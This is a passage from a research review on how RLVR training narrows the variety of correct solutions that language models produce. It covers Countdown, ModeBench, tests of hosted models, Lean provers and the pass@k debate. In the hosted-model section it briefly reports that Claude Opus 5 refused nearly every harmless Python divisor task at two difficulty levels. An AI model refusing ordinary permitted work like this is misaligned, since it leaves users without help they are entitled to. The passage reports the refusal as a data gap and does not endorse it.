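The change over training is better evidence that the model had not unlearned these solutions. Its completion rate from a supplied opening rose in both runs, whereas unlearning should have lowered it. On 359 openings that the researchers tested at both PPO checkpoints, the rate rose by 0.107 (95% confidence interval 0.073 to 0.143). The late model also did better than chance, since only about 7% of the possible arithmetic paths from a supplied opening reach the target.

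Zhou and Li then found 28 openings that the PPO model had used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never used in 320 rollouts at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the step-275 model completed a valid solution 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model. The difference is within the margin of error, but it gives no sign that the model had become worse at completing these solutions.

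So the model mostly kept the ability to finish the solutions it had once used and then dropped. This may not be true of every missing solution, since the completion rate was only 8.7% in a larger set of 276 openings that the late model never used. The completion rate from a supplied opening was also much lower for four-number puzzles than for three-number ones, at 4.9%. That was still above the 1.3% of paths that reach the target and the model's own 1.5% at step 50.

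Training concentrated starts on fewer openings, as expected from the feedback loop in the toy policy, but it improved finishing. Zhou and Li calculate that better finishing accounts for about two thirds of the PPO model's gain in accuracy after step 50, and the shift between openings accounts for the other third.

Starts narrowed most in the GRPO model's written reasoning. The entropy of the first operation it tried fell from 2.225 to 0.081, equivalent to going from about nine equally common openings to about one. A sample on the model card illustrates how this can go wrong. Asked to make 16 from 37, 15, 4 and 13, the model began with 37 − 15 − 4 − 13 and spent its next five attempts changing signs and order. It tried three expressions with multiplication and division, then submitted one it had already calculated as 39. It never tried dividing 37 + 15 by 13, which is how the solution (37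 + 15) ÷ 13 × 4 = 16 begins.

### Recovering the missing solutions

If the model can still finish the missing solutions, they may be recoverable without retraining. Zhou and Li tried several methods on the step-275 PPO model. They chose the settings on 50 puzzles and tested them on the other 100, with 64 rollouts each.

| Method | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.278 | 0.111 |
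| Ask for a different valid method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Force a different first operation | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Mix in step-50 token scores during reasoning | 0.277 | 0.124 |
| Average layers 20–28 with their step-50 weights | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Draw half the rollouts from step 50 | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Asking for a different method had little effect. Forcing a different operation didn't help either, perhaps because it kept the model's usual first number, and an operation alone doesn't specify a workable calculation.

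Drawing half the rollouts from the step-50 checkpoint nearly doubled coverage but cut accuracy from 0.278 to 0.161, because the earlier model is wrong most of the time. The lower accuracy may be acceptable if a program can check every answer and only one needs to be right, but it would not be acceptable for a user who asks only once.

Layer interpolation was the most attractive option in this test. The researchers replaced the weights in layers 20 to 28 with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275, which raised coverage by 37%. Accuracy also rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

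Interpolation also recovered solutions in the GRPO run, but so far only the PPO run has shown a gain in coverage without a loss of accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *Boundary Fragility in Chunked Robot Manipulation and Post-Training*, a later paper by the Countdown study's first author, blended layers 16 to 32 of the step-450 GRPO model with earlier weights. Coverage rose from 0.203 to 0.340, but accuracy (pass@1) fell from 0.430 to 0.316. Using the blended model only for the first arithmetic step gave a coverage of 0.289 and an accuracy of 0.366.

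Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, increases coverage more than the table suggests. Zhou and Li raised it to as high as 2.0 in a separate test on all 150 puzzles, with 320 rollouts each. Combined with a rule that discards tokens far less probable than the most probable one, this increased coverage from 0.108 to 0.194 but lowered pass@1 from 0.284 to 0.238. Without that rule, accuracy at the same temperature fell to between 1% and 3%. Even the best setting's coverage was well below the step-50 model's 0.337.

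Earlier work had found old checkpoints useful in this way. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, averaged the weights of early and late checkpoints from supervised training, which improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, spread 64 rollouts over eight checkpoints of a GRPO run. This raised the chance of at least one success by 4 to 19 percentage points on three sets of competition problems, compared with drawing all 64 from the final model.

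Zhou and Li argue that such methods work because they bring back openings that the model no longer chooses late in training. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, they spread the PPO model's attempts evenly over the openings that the solver had identified as workable, and compared this with ordinary sampling using the same number of tokens. This raised coverage by 0.077 at step 275 but made no difference at step 50, when the model still varied its openings by itself. The method needs a solver to identify the workable openings first, so it is more a test of the explanation than a practical remedy.

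### Larger models and ordinary mathematics

No program can list every valid solution to an ordinary mathematics problem. For six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, Zhou and Li therefore measured how much the first complete calculation varied across responses. They compared 7B and 14B models (about 7 and 14 billion parameters) before and after RLVR. The trained versions come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, without supervised training first. The OLMo-3 model went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT) and then direct preference optimization on pairs of answers (DPO) before RLVR.

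| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.063 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleRL | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.377 | 0.774 | 1.207 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SimpleRL | 0.546 | 0.774 | 0.711 |
| OLMo-3 7B after SFT | 0.447 | 0.781 | 1.189 |
| OLMo-3 7B after DPO | 0.508 | 0.784 | 1.269 |
| OLMo-3 7B after RLVR | 0.613 | 0.828 | 1.137 |

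Direct RLVR reduced the entropy by 30% in the 7B model and 41% in the 14B model. Fewer wrong answers could explain part of that, but the drop is larger among correct GSM8K answers alone, from 0.894 to 0.285 at 7B and from 0.970 to 0.300 at 14B. Both of these drops are like going from about two and a half equally common first calculations to about one and a third.

On these benchmarks, the models began their attempts in fewer ways, but the share of problems solved within 64 attempts barely changed at either size. On Countdown, by contrast, the smaller PPO model found fewer solutions and solved fewer puzzles.

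The SimpleRL model also still seems able to solve problems from openings it doesn't use. Zhou and Li gave it first calculations that the 7B base model had produced but the SimpleRL version hadn't in 64 attempts. It then solved 85% of the GSM8K cases and 71% of the cases from MATH500, which has harder problems. This is weaker evidence than the Countdown test, because the model could have gone back to its usual method after the supplied calculation.

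The first calculation also only roughly indicates which solution mode is used. For example, the OLMo-3 solution to the cookie problem started by working backward and then continued with an equation.

OLMo-3 gained 10.5 percentage points of accuracy during RLVR, and its entropy fell by only 10%, to slightly below its level after SFT. Zhou and Li conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model's openings as sharply as it did in SimpleRL. They found a similar pattern in a 1.5B model that learned from a teacher's solutions before RL. Its accuracy rose by 6.5 points on GSM8K, where its entropy rose slightly, and by 9.9 points on MATH500, where its entropy fell slightly.

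It is less clear that the earlier stages protected OLMo-3, because its comparison starts after SFT and leaves out anything SFT had already removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) started from the OLMo-3 base model and measured how much responses varied in meaning on 15 tasks. In the version trained to reason at length, SFT on text from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. DPO removed another 4% and RLVR restored 4%. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

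These results seem to reverse the comparison between OLMo-3 and SimpleRL, but the two studies measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning and compared only the final responses, including wrong ones. On that measure, two responses that reach 50 cookies by different methods could look nearly identical. Their directly trained models also learned much less, solving between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the staged reasoning model. They may have kept their diversity partly because training changed them so little.

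The effect of an RLVR stage may also depend on how much variety is left when it begins. In another staged version of OLMo-3, trained to answer without long reasoning, the RLVR stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this version still had variety to lose, whereas SFT had already narrowed the reasoning version. SimpleRL and OLMo-3 differ in their base models, data and training recipes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of staging. A direct test would apply the same reinforcement learning to the same base model with and without the earlier stages.

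Countdown solutions are also too short to show at what point training loses longer solutions. After the opening, only about 6 to 10 tokens of arithmetic remain, so the first step decides a large part of the solution. In a mathematics problem, hundreds of tokens may follow the first calculation, with more chances to make a mistake or choose between methods.

Zhou and Li found signs of this even within Countdown. They gave the PPO model partial solutions to 534 four-number puzzles, cut off at four depths. The late checkpoint was better than the early one at finishing them, but its advantage shrank as more of the calculation remained. In a long proof, a model might still start in many different ways but lose a method that branches off halfway through. A measure based on the first calculation would miss that loss.

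## ModeBench: five tasks with many correct answers

Countdown is a single puzzle, so results from it may not hold for other tasks. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark of five tasks, each with several correct answers and a program that can tell them apart. They used it to compare models before and after RLVR, and then to test seven models that companies offer online.

### How the checker identifies a mode

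ModeBench has five difficulty levels. Each task has 384 training problems and 128 test problems at each level. The last column below gives the average number of known modes per Level 1 test problem, with the range in brackets.

| Task | What the model writes | What defines a mode | Known modes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank points of a network | The colours chosen | 6.3 (4–12) |
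| Countdown | An expression that reaches a target | The calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 (2–8) |
| Python factors | A one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The four divisors returned | 229 (16–1,512) |
| MathIR | A series of operations that solves an equation | The equations along the way | 5 |
| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients that meets nutrition limits | The set of ingredients | 18 (8–40) |

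One graph problem has six points and three colours, numbered 1 to 3. Three points already have colours, and the model has to colour the rest so that no two connected points match. The only valid answers are 113, 131, 313 and 331. The checker tests every connection and returns either a failure or the three digits, which are the mode's name.

In a MathIR problem, the model solves x/2 − 9 = −1 by choosing operations from a menu. It can add 9 to get x/2 = 8 and then double, or double first to get x − 18 = −2 and then add 18. Both routes end at x = 16, but the checker carries out each operation and records the routes as different modes.

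The Python task has so many modes because its choices multiply. For each of the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93, the function has to return a divisor other than 1 or the number itself. There are four options for 18 and two for each of the others, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes. Always returning the smallest divisor gives one mode and always returning the largest gives another. Most of the other 30 mix large and small divisors in ways no programmer would have reason to want.

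The training prompts ask for only the answer, without written reasoning. ModeBench therefore measures variety in the answers and the routes written in them, but not in the unwritten reasoning that could lead to the same answer.

### A measure that ignores accuracy

Pairwise correct-mode diversity, or PCMD, is the chance that two correct responses to the same problem belong to different modes. If q(c) is the share of correct responses in mode c, then

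PCMD = 1 − Σ q(c)²

For shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the squares add up to 0.815, so PCMD is 0.185. The effective number of modes is 1/(1 − PCMD), or 1.23. The entropy formula that Yu and colleagues use gives 1.48 for the same shares, because squaring gives rare modes less weight. Effective numbers from the two formulas aren't directly comparable.

Counting the distinct correct answers in a set of samples is simpler, but the count, like mode coverage, rises with accuracy. Here are two hypothetical policies for a problem with three modes.

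| Accuracy | Shares of the three modes | PCMD | Expected distinct correct answers in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Equal | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.185 | 1.64 |

The second policy looks more than twice as diverse by the count, but nine out of ten of its correct answers are the same.

Estimating PCMD requires at least two correct responses to a problem, so the average leaves out problems that a model solves once or never. Training can change which problems qualify, so the average may change partly because it covers different problems.

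### Before and after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each Level 1 task with three algorithms, using five random seeds. Each run made eight passes through the training problems with 16 rollouts per problem.

The algorithms were GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward instead. If 2 of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.875 under Dr. GRPO, 2.65 under GRPO and 7 under MaxRL.

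PCMD was lower after training in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm. In Python, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO. The share of correct responses rose in all the Dr. GRPO comparisons, so lower overall accuracy can't explain that drop. But the correct responses may have come from fewer problems, which would also reduce the count.

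To keep the averages comparable, the researchers ran a further test on graph colouring and PantryPlan. They drew 64 new responses per problem and compared only problems that the model had solved at least twice both before and after training. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and two smaller models. PCMD fell after Dr. GRPO training for every model on both tasks, and in all 30 comparisons of individual seeds.

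d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, if each mode has its own logit as in the toy policy, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL push the policy in the same average direction at different speeds. The two algorithms' results are therefore not independent confirmations of the feedback explanation, though they do fit it.

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, lost nearly all the variety in its responses. Before Dr. GRPO training, an average of 7.99 out of eight responses to a Python problem were different. By the end, all eight were identical in each of the five runs. Poorly chosen training settings could have caused this, so the researchers also tuned the settings for accuracy on each task. With the tuned settings, PCMD on PantryPlan still fell from 0.91 before training to 0.09.

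Training didn't always help the models solve more problems. Across three models and five tasks, Dr. GRPO raised the share of correct responses in all 15 cases but raised pass@8 in only nine.

### Seven hosted models

In September 2026, d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven hosted models on 1,920 problems from Levels 1 to 3, with eight responses to each. The first two columns below average 13 of the 15 combinations of task and level. They omit Python at Levels 2 and 3, where Claude Opus 5 refused nearly every problem. The last column omits Python at all levels.

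| Model | PCMD | Effective modes | Distinct correct answers in 8, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.320 | 1.47 | 1.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.302 | 1.43 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.239 | 1.31 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.226 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.215 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.142 | 1.17 | 1.35 |

Every model had fewer than 1.5 effective modes, even though each solved more than 99% of the Level 3 problems outside Python. On Level 3 graph colouring, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were correct, but a set of eight responses contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. Two responses to the same problem matched 95% of the time, compared with about 19% if the model had used all the valid colourings equally.

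The averages combine tasks with very different scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had a PCMD of 0.53 on Level 1 PantryPlan, or about two effective modes, and zero on MathIR at Levels 2 and 3. Without MathIR, the highest of the seven effective numbers of modes rises to 1.58.

These results can't show how much of the narrowness came from reinforcement learning, because the researchers had no earlier checkpoints of the hosted models. Other training stages can remove variety too. Karouzos and colleagues studied the version of OLMo-3 that answers without long reasoning. Averaged over 15 tasks, they attribute a loss of 38% of the base model's diversity to supervised fine-tuning, 23% to preference training and only 5% to RLVR.

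### Sampling more, or differently

Someone who needs several solutions could ask a model for more responses. For each task and level, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol to each of 32 problems.

| Task | Distinct correct answers in 512, Levels 1 / 2 / 3 | Known modes per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2.53 / 2.63 / 1.72 | At least 4 at Level 1 |
| MathIR | 1.91 / 1.00 / 0.97 | At least 5 |
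| Python factors | 3.75 / 1.44 / 1.34 | About 222 / 336 / 355 |
| PantryPlan | Between 4.88 and 6.91 | About 16 to 17 |

A mode with a probability of 0.6% would appear at least once in 512 draws about 95% of the time, so most of the missing modes are probably rarer than that. PantryPlan was the only task where further sampling still found many new modes. Going from 256 to 512 draws added 0.6 to 0.7 modes per problem there, compared with at most 0.27 in graph colouring.

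Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 helped GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat. With its reasoning switched off, the number of distinct correct answers in eight responses rose from 0.67 to 1.15, while accuracy fell from 62% to 56%. About 0.14 of the gain in distinct answers came from solving more problems, and the rest came from finding more answers to the same problem. Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 97% to 21% between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5, as most responses ran until they reached the length limit. Raising the temperature barely helped the 0.5B model after Dr. GRPO. Its PCMD never exceeded 0.021 in the four tasks with enough correct answers, at any of six temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0.

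Combining two models is another option, since they may have settled on different answers. For all 21 pairs of hosted models, the researchers took four responses from each and compared the mixture with eight responses from either model alone. Every mixture contained more distinct solutions than the average of its two members, by 0.12 to 0.27 modes. But only ten mixtures beat the more diverse model of the pair, which a user could choose instead. The gains are small even though these models come from five companies, and models that share a starting point and training data might overlap more.

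### Varied prompts and Lean proofs

The hosted models' zero diversity on the harder MathIR problems in the main test came partly from the prompts, which included advice about the order of operations. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed the advice, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained about 0.87 more distinct solutions at both Level 2 and Level 3. The 0.5B models trained with RLVR still gave one solution per problem without it.

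A prompt can also ask for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tried this on a set of simple questions. Coverage for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 6% with one answer to 48% with up to ten and 89% with up to fifty. Verbalized sampling, which asks the model to state a probability for each answer, did about as well as asking for all the answers. These questions were probably much easier than ModeBench problems, where each extra answer has to satisfy several constraints.

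Varied prompts had opposite effects on two models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL on 244 theorems. With ordinary sampling, the model proved 38 of them within 16 attempts, 42 within 32, and still 42 within 64.

Burton then used a fixed schedule of prompts, most of which supplied a different opening command for the proof, such as "simp" (simplify) or "intro" (introduce a variable). With these prompts, the model proved 55 theorems within 16 attempts and 60 within 64. Burton also ran several control conditions, with 16 attempts each, to test whether any change to the prompt would have worked.

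| Prompts given to the RL-trained prover | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant comments added | 25 |
| Same prompt each time | 38 |
| Instructions reworded | 38 |
| Hints in plain English about how to begin | 48 |
| Schedule of opening commands | 55 |

Rewording didn't help, so the gain came from suggesting how to begin. This fits the Countdown results, where models could often finish solutions they no longer started on their own.

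Over three seeds, the RL-trained prover proved an average of 12.3 more theorems with the schedule. Goedel-Prover, which had only supervised training, proved 10.0 fewer and did worse in every seed. Burton suggests that reinforcement learning had trained the first model away from useful openings, while Goedel-Prover was already trying a broad range of them.

That explanation rests on one supervised model, and Burton concedes that a model that already proves many theorems may have less to gain. But this alternative doesn't fit all the data either. A second RL-trained prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proved 126 theorems without help and gained one from the schedule, while Goedel-Prover proved 90 in the matching run and lost five. With ordinary sampling, Goedel-Prover also proved no more theorems in 32 attempts than in 16, so a plateau alone isn't a sign of reinforcement learning.

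The developers' own results contradict the first half of Burton's strongest claim, that reinforcement learning both created the V1.5 prover's ability and narrowed it. Burton bases this claim on the base model proving nothing in the same tests. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base model proved 29.7% of the same benchmark within 128 attempts when its prompt included three example proofs. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 50.4%, and reinforcement learning to 51.6%. DeepSeek's model card for the RL-trained prover lists higher scores for the three stages (42.2%, 57.4% and 60.2%), but the pattern is the same. Most of the improvement over the base model came from the supervised stage, which may also have caused some of the narrowing. DeepSeek released the model from that stage, so running Burton's schedule on it would test this directly.

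The plateau may also depend on the test settings. The RL-trained prover solved 51.6% of the theorems in Xin and colleagues' test but 17% in Burton's, which used 64 attempts instead of 128, a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0, and half the maximum length. Some of the schedule's benefit could come from compensating for settings that didn't suit the model.

Burton also found that, for 120 of the 244 theorems, every sampled attempt opened with the same command. This count somewhat overstates the narrowing, because sampling stopped at the first valid proof, which left few attempts to compare for the theorems the model solved. Most of the counted attempts also failed, so the figure describes where the model searched rather than how many kinds of correct proof it could write.

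### Are extra modes useful?

A model that always finds one correct answer may be all a user needs. d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that counting modes does not measure their value, and that an unusual solution can be riskier or more expensive than the common one. This objection is strongest for Python, where many modes are arbitrary combinations of divisors. When the researchers counted a divisor and its partner (such as 2 and 9 for 18) as the same choice, the difference in distinct answers between two trained models fell from 0.43 to 0.08 at Level 2 and disappeared at Level 3.

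Alternative answers are useful if a problem's constraints change after the model has answered. Suppose a model answers the graph problem eight times, always with 113, and then the first blank point can no longer have colour 1. All eight answers fail, but a set that included 313 would still contain a valid one.

The researchers simulated such changes by removing one option from each task, such as an ingredient or an arithmetic operation. They used only removals that ruled out some, but not all, known solutions. They compared ordinary RLVR models with more diverse models that had also practised stored solutions during training. To limit the effect of accuracy, they took four correct answers from each model and checked whether any still worked after the removal.

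| Task | Advantage of the more diverse model, Dr. GRPO | Advantage of the more diverse model, MaxRL |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 19.7 points | 11.0 points |
| Countdown | 9.6 points | 0.1 points |
| Python factors | 7.7 points | 5.7 points |
| MathIR | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| PantryPlan | 9.8 points | 6.6 points |

The more diverse models did better on tasks where they had kept several modes. They gained almost nothing on MathIR, where they too gave nearly the same solution every time. On Countdown under MaxRL, the result reversed when two options were removed, and the more diverse model did 4.9 points worse.

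Practising stored solutions changes a model in other ways, so diversity may not account for the whole advantage. The test also assumes that something rules out the usual answer, and it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. If it's rare, or if solving the changed problem from scratch takes little effort, a second mode is of little use to the user.

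## Mathematics benchmarks and the dispute over pass@k

On Countdown, the PPO run stopped solving 33 of the 91 puzzles it had solved earlier. Since April 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether RLVR also makes models unable to solve some ordinary mathematics problems they could solve before. Most of the evidence comes from comparing pass@k before and after training, and pass@k can fall while average accuracy rises.

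Suppose a benchmark has one easy problem and one hard one. Before training, a model solves the easy problem in 50% of attempts and the hard one in 1%. After training, it solves the easy one in 95% and the hard one in 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Average solved before training | Average solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 47.6% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| 16 | 57.4% | 50.8% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 61.3% |
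| 4,096 | 100% | 99.2% |

The trained model is ahead with up to four attempts per problem, and the starting model is ahead with five or more. The trained model's whole deficit at 256 attempts comes from the hard problem. It can still solve that problem, with a 98% chance of doing so within 4,096 attempts. A claim that a model can no longer solve a problem therefore only makes sense for a stated number of attempts.

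### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with images. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, and most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew between 128 and 1,024 responses per problem.

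The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems, the 7B base model solved 23, and its SimpleRL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of about 50 programming problems, another trained model failed to solve four that its base model solved, and solved one that its base model did not.

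Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the accuracy gain and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. The toy policy also gained most of its accuracy early in training and did most of its narrowing later.

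Simple adjustments didn't close the gap. Drawing 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly. Adding a KL penalty left accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding fundamentally new reasoning. Their evidence that training shrinks the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than their evidence that the base model sets an upper limit on the trained model's reasoning. They measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's responses to show that it could already produce that reasoning, but they did so on only two AIME problems.

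The shrinkage isn't universal either. After a short run, three of the six algorithms they tried had a pass@256 slightly above the base model's on the 821 test problems. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5B model at its best temperature before and after GRPO. The model solved about the same share of MATH-500 problems within 64 attempts, and after training it solved no new test problems.

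By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Since R1 was itself trained with RL, this shows that an RL-trained teacher can widen the range of problems a student solves, regardless of how RL affected the teacher's own range.

### Counting the problems lost and gained

A model's average score can stay the same even if it becomes able to solve some problems and unable to solve others. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models problem by problem, counting a problem as solved if at least one response passed the check. For most models, they sampled between 1,024 and 16,384 responses per problem, depending on the benchmark. The tests covered mathematics, code, science, logic and factual questions.

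| Trained model | Solved before and after | Lost | Gained | Share of earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 6.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 2.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 104 | 83 | 12.0% |

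Every model lost more problems than it gained. The ProRL result is the most striking, because its developers had trained it for an unusually long time to expand what it could solve, and four of them are also authors of this study. Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains are compatible with no real change, because a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

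The larger models lost a smaller share, but they also had different training recipes. Most of the starting models had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which left few new problems for them to learn to solve. The starting models for both 7B rows solved all 30 AIME 2025 problems at this budget.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether any further training would have had the same effect. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with supervised fine-tuning and another with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same dataset. At 256 attempts per problem on OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad-level problems, the fine-tuned model gained 49 problems and lost 25, while the DAPO model gained 25 and lost 61. So further training on this data doesn't always cause a net loss.

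### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All these counts depend on the final answer, so with enough attempts a model can get a problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts at each, and nearly all of them within 8,192.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that many of the base models' correct answers come from faulty reasoning. One AIME 2024 problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, but still got the right answer, 480.

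CoT-Pass@K, proposed as a stricter measure than pass@k, counts a response only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. An 8B language model judged each solution three times. By ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its DAPO-trained version. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

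Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of rollouts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.34 and the standard deviation 0.474. Under GRPO, the average advantage is (0.9 − 0.34)/0.474 = +1.18 for correct reasoning and (0.1 − 0.34)/0.474 = −0.51 for flawed reasoning. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, as long as it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. But two valid methods that are equally reliable get the same average advantage, so this result doesn't rule out losing one of them.

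Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about lucky answers and read some of the solutions themselves. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid solutions for five of six such problems from the base model and four of six from the trained model.

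These samples are small, but people read them, whereas the 8B judge makes mistakes. Its instructions also treat a missing step as an error, which could penalize a base model that writes short solutions. Lucky guesses can't explain the results on code, where a program has to pass a set of tests and the base models still overtook the trained ones. Flawed reasoning probably explains some of the base models' lead on AIME, but much less of their lead elsewhere.

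### Training on problems the model already solves

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what the fall means. They argue that ordinary RLVR spends most of its updates where pass@k has no room to rise. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

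k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass@256 rises 256 times as fast as p when p is zero, but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ times as fast when p is 1/8. One success in a group of eight rollouts suggests that p is around 1/8, where pass@256 is already within 10⁻¹⁴ of 1. Further updates on that problem can still raise pass@1, but they also concentrate the policy on responses that were already likely. Chen and colleagues call these updates overtraining.

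Treating each problem separately makes the conclusion too strong, because an update on a solved problem also changes how the model answers other problems. With overtraining, these changes could make the model fail problems it could previously solve, but they could also help it solve new ones.

To test the idea, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through about 7,500 problems. The share of problems with at least seven of eight rollouts correct grew from 16% to 64%. Averaged over OlympiadBench and Minerva, pass@1 rose only slightly between epochs 5 and 20, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

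They then counted the individual problems the model solved on these two benchmarks and AIME 2025. Before training, the model solved 711 of 976 problems within 256 attempts. By epoch 20, it no longer solved 152 of those, but it solved 38 of the 265 it had not solved before.

Some of these changes are sampling noise. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and the two sets of 256 responses contain c successes in total, the chance that all of them fall in the later set is roughly 1 in 2^c, or 50% for one success and 3% for five.

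| Number of successes behind the change | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 61 |
| 2 to 4 | 14 | 59 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 32 |

There are far too many losses to be noise, but most of the gains are uncertain. Chen and colleagues also point to 68 initially unsolved problems that the model solved at two or more checkpoints in a row. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have been able to solve these problems before training. If its success rate on a problem was always 1 in 256, the first set of samples would contain no correct solution 37% of the time, and two later sets would both contain one 40% of the time. A second set of samples from the base model would help show which problems the model could solve only after training.

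A further experiment trained only on problems that the model solved a particular number of times in eight rollouts. Using only problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while using only problems with more successes tended to lower it.

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail, because all the advantages are zero. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, so every update shifted probability from the sampled wrong answers to other answers, including rare correct ones. This version of training only penalized wrong answers, while the version limited to problems with eight successes only reinforced correct ones. The difference in pass@256 may therefore be due as much to penalizing wrong answers as to the choice of problems.

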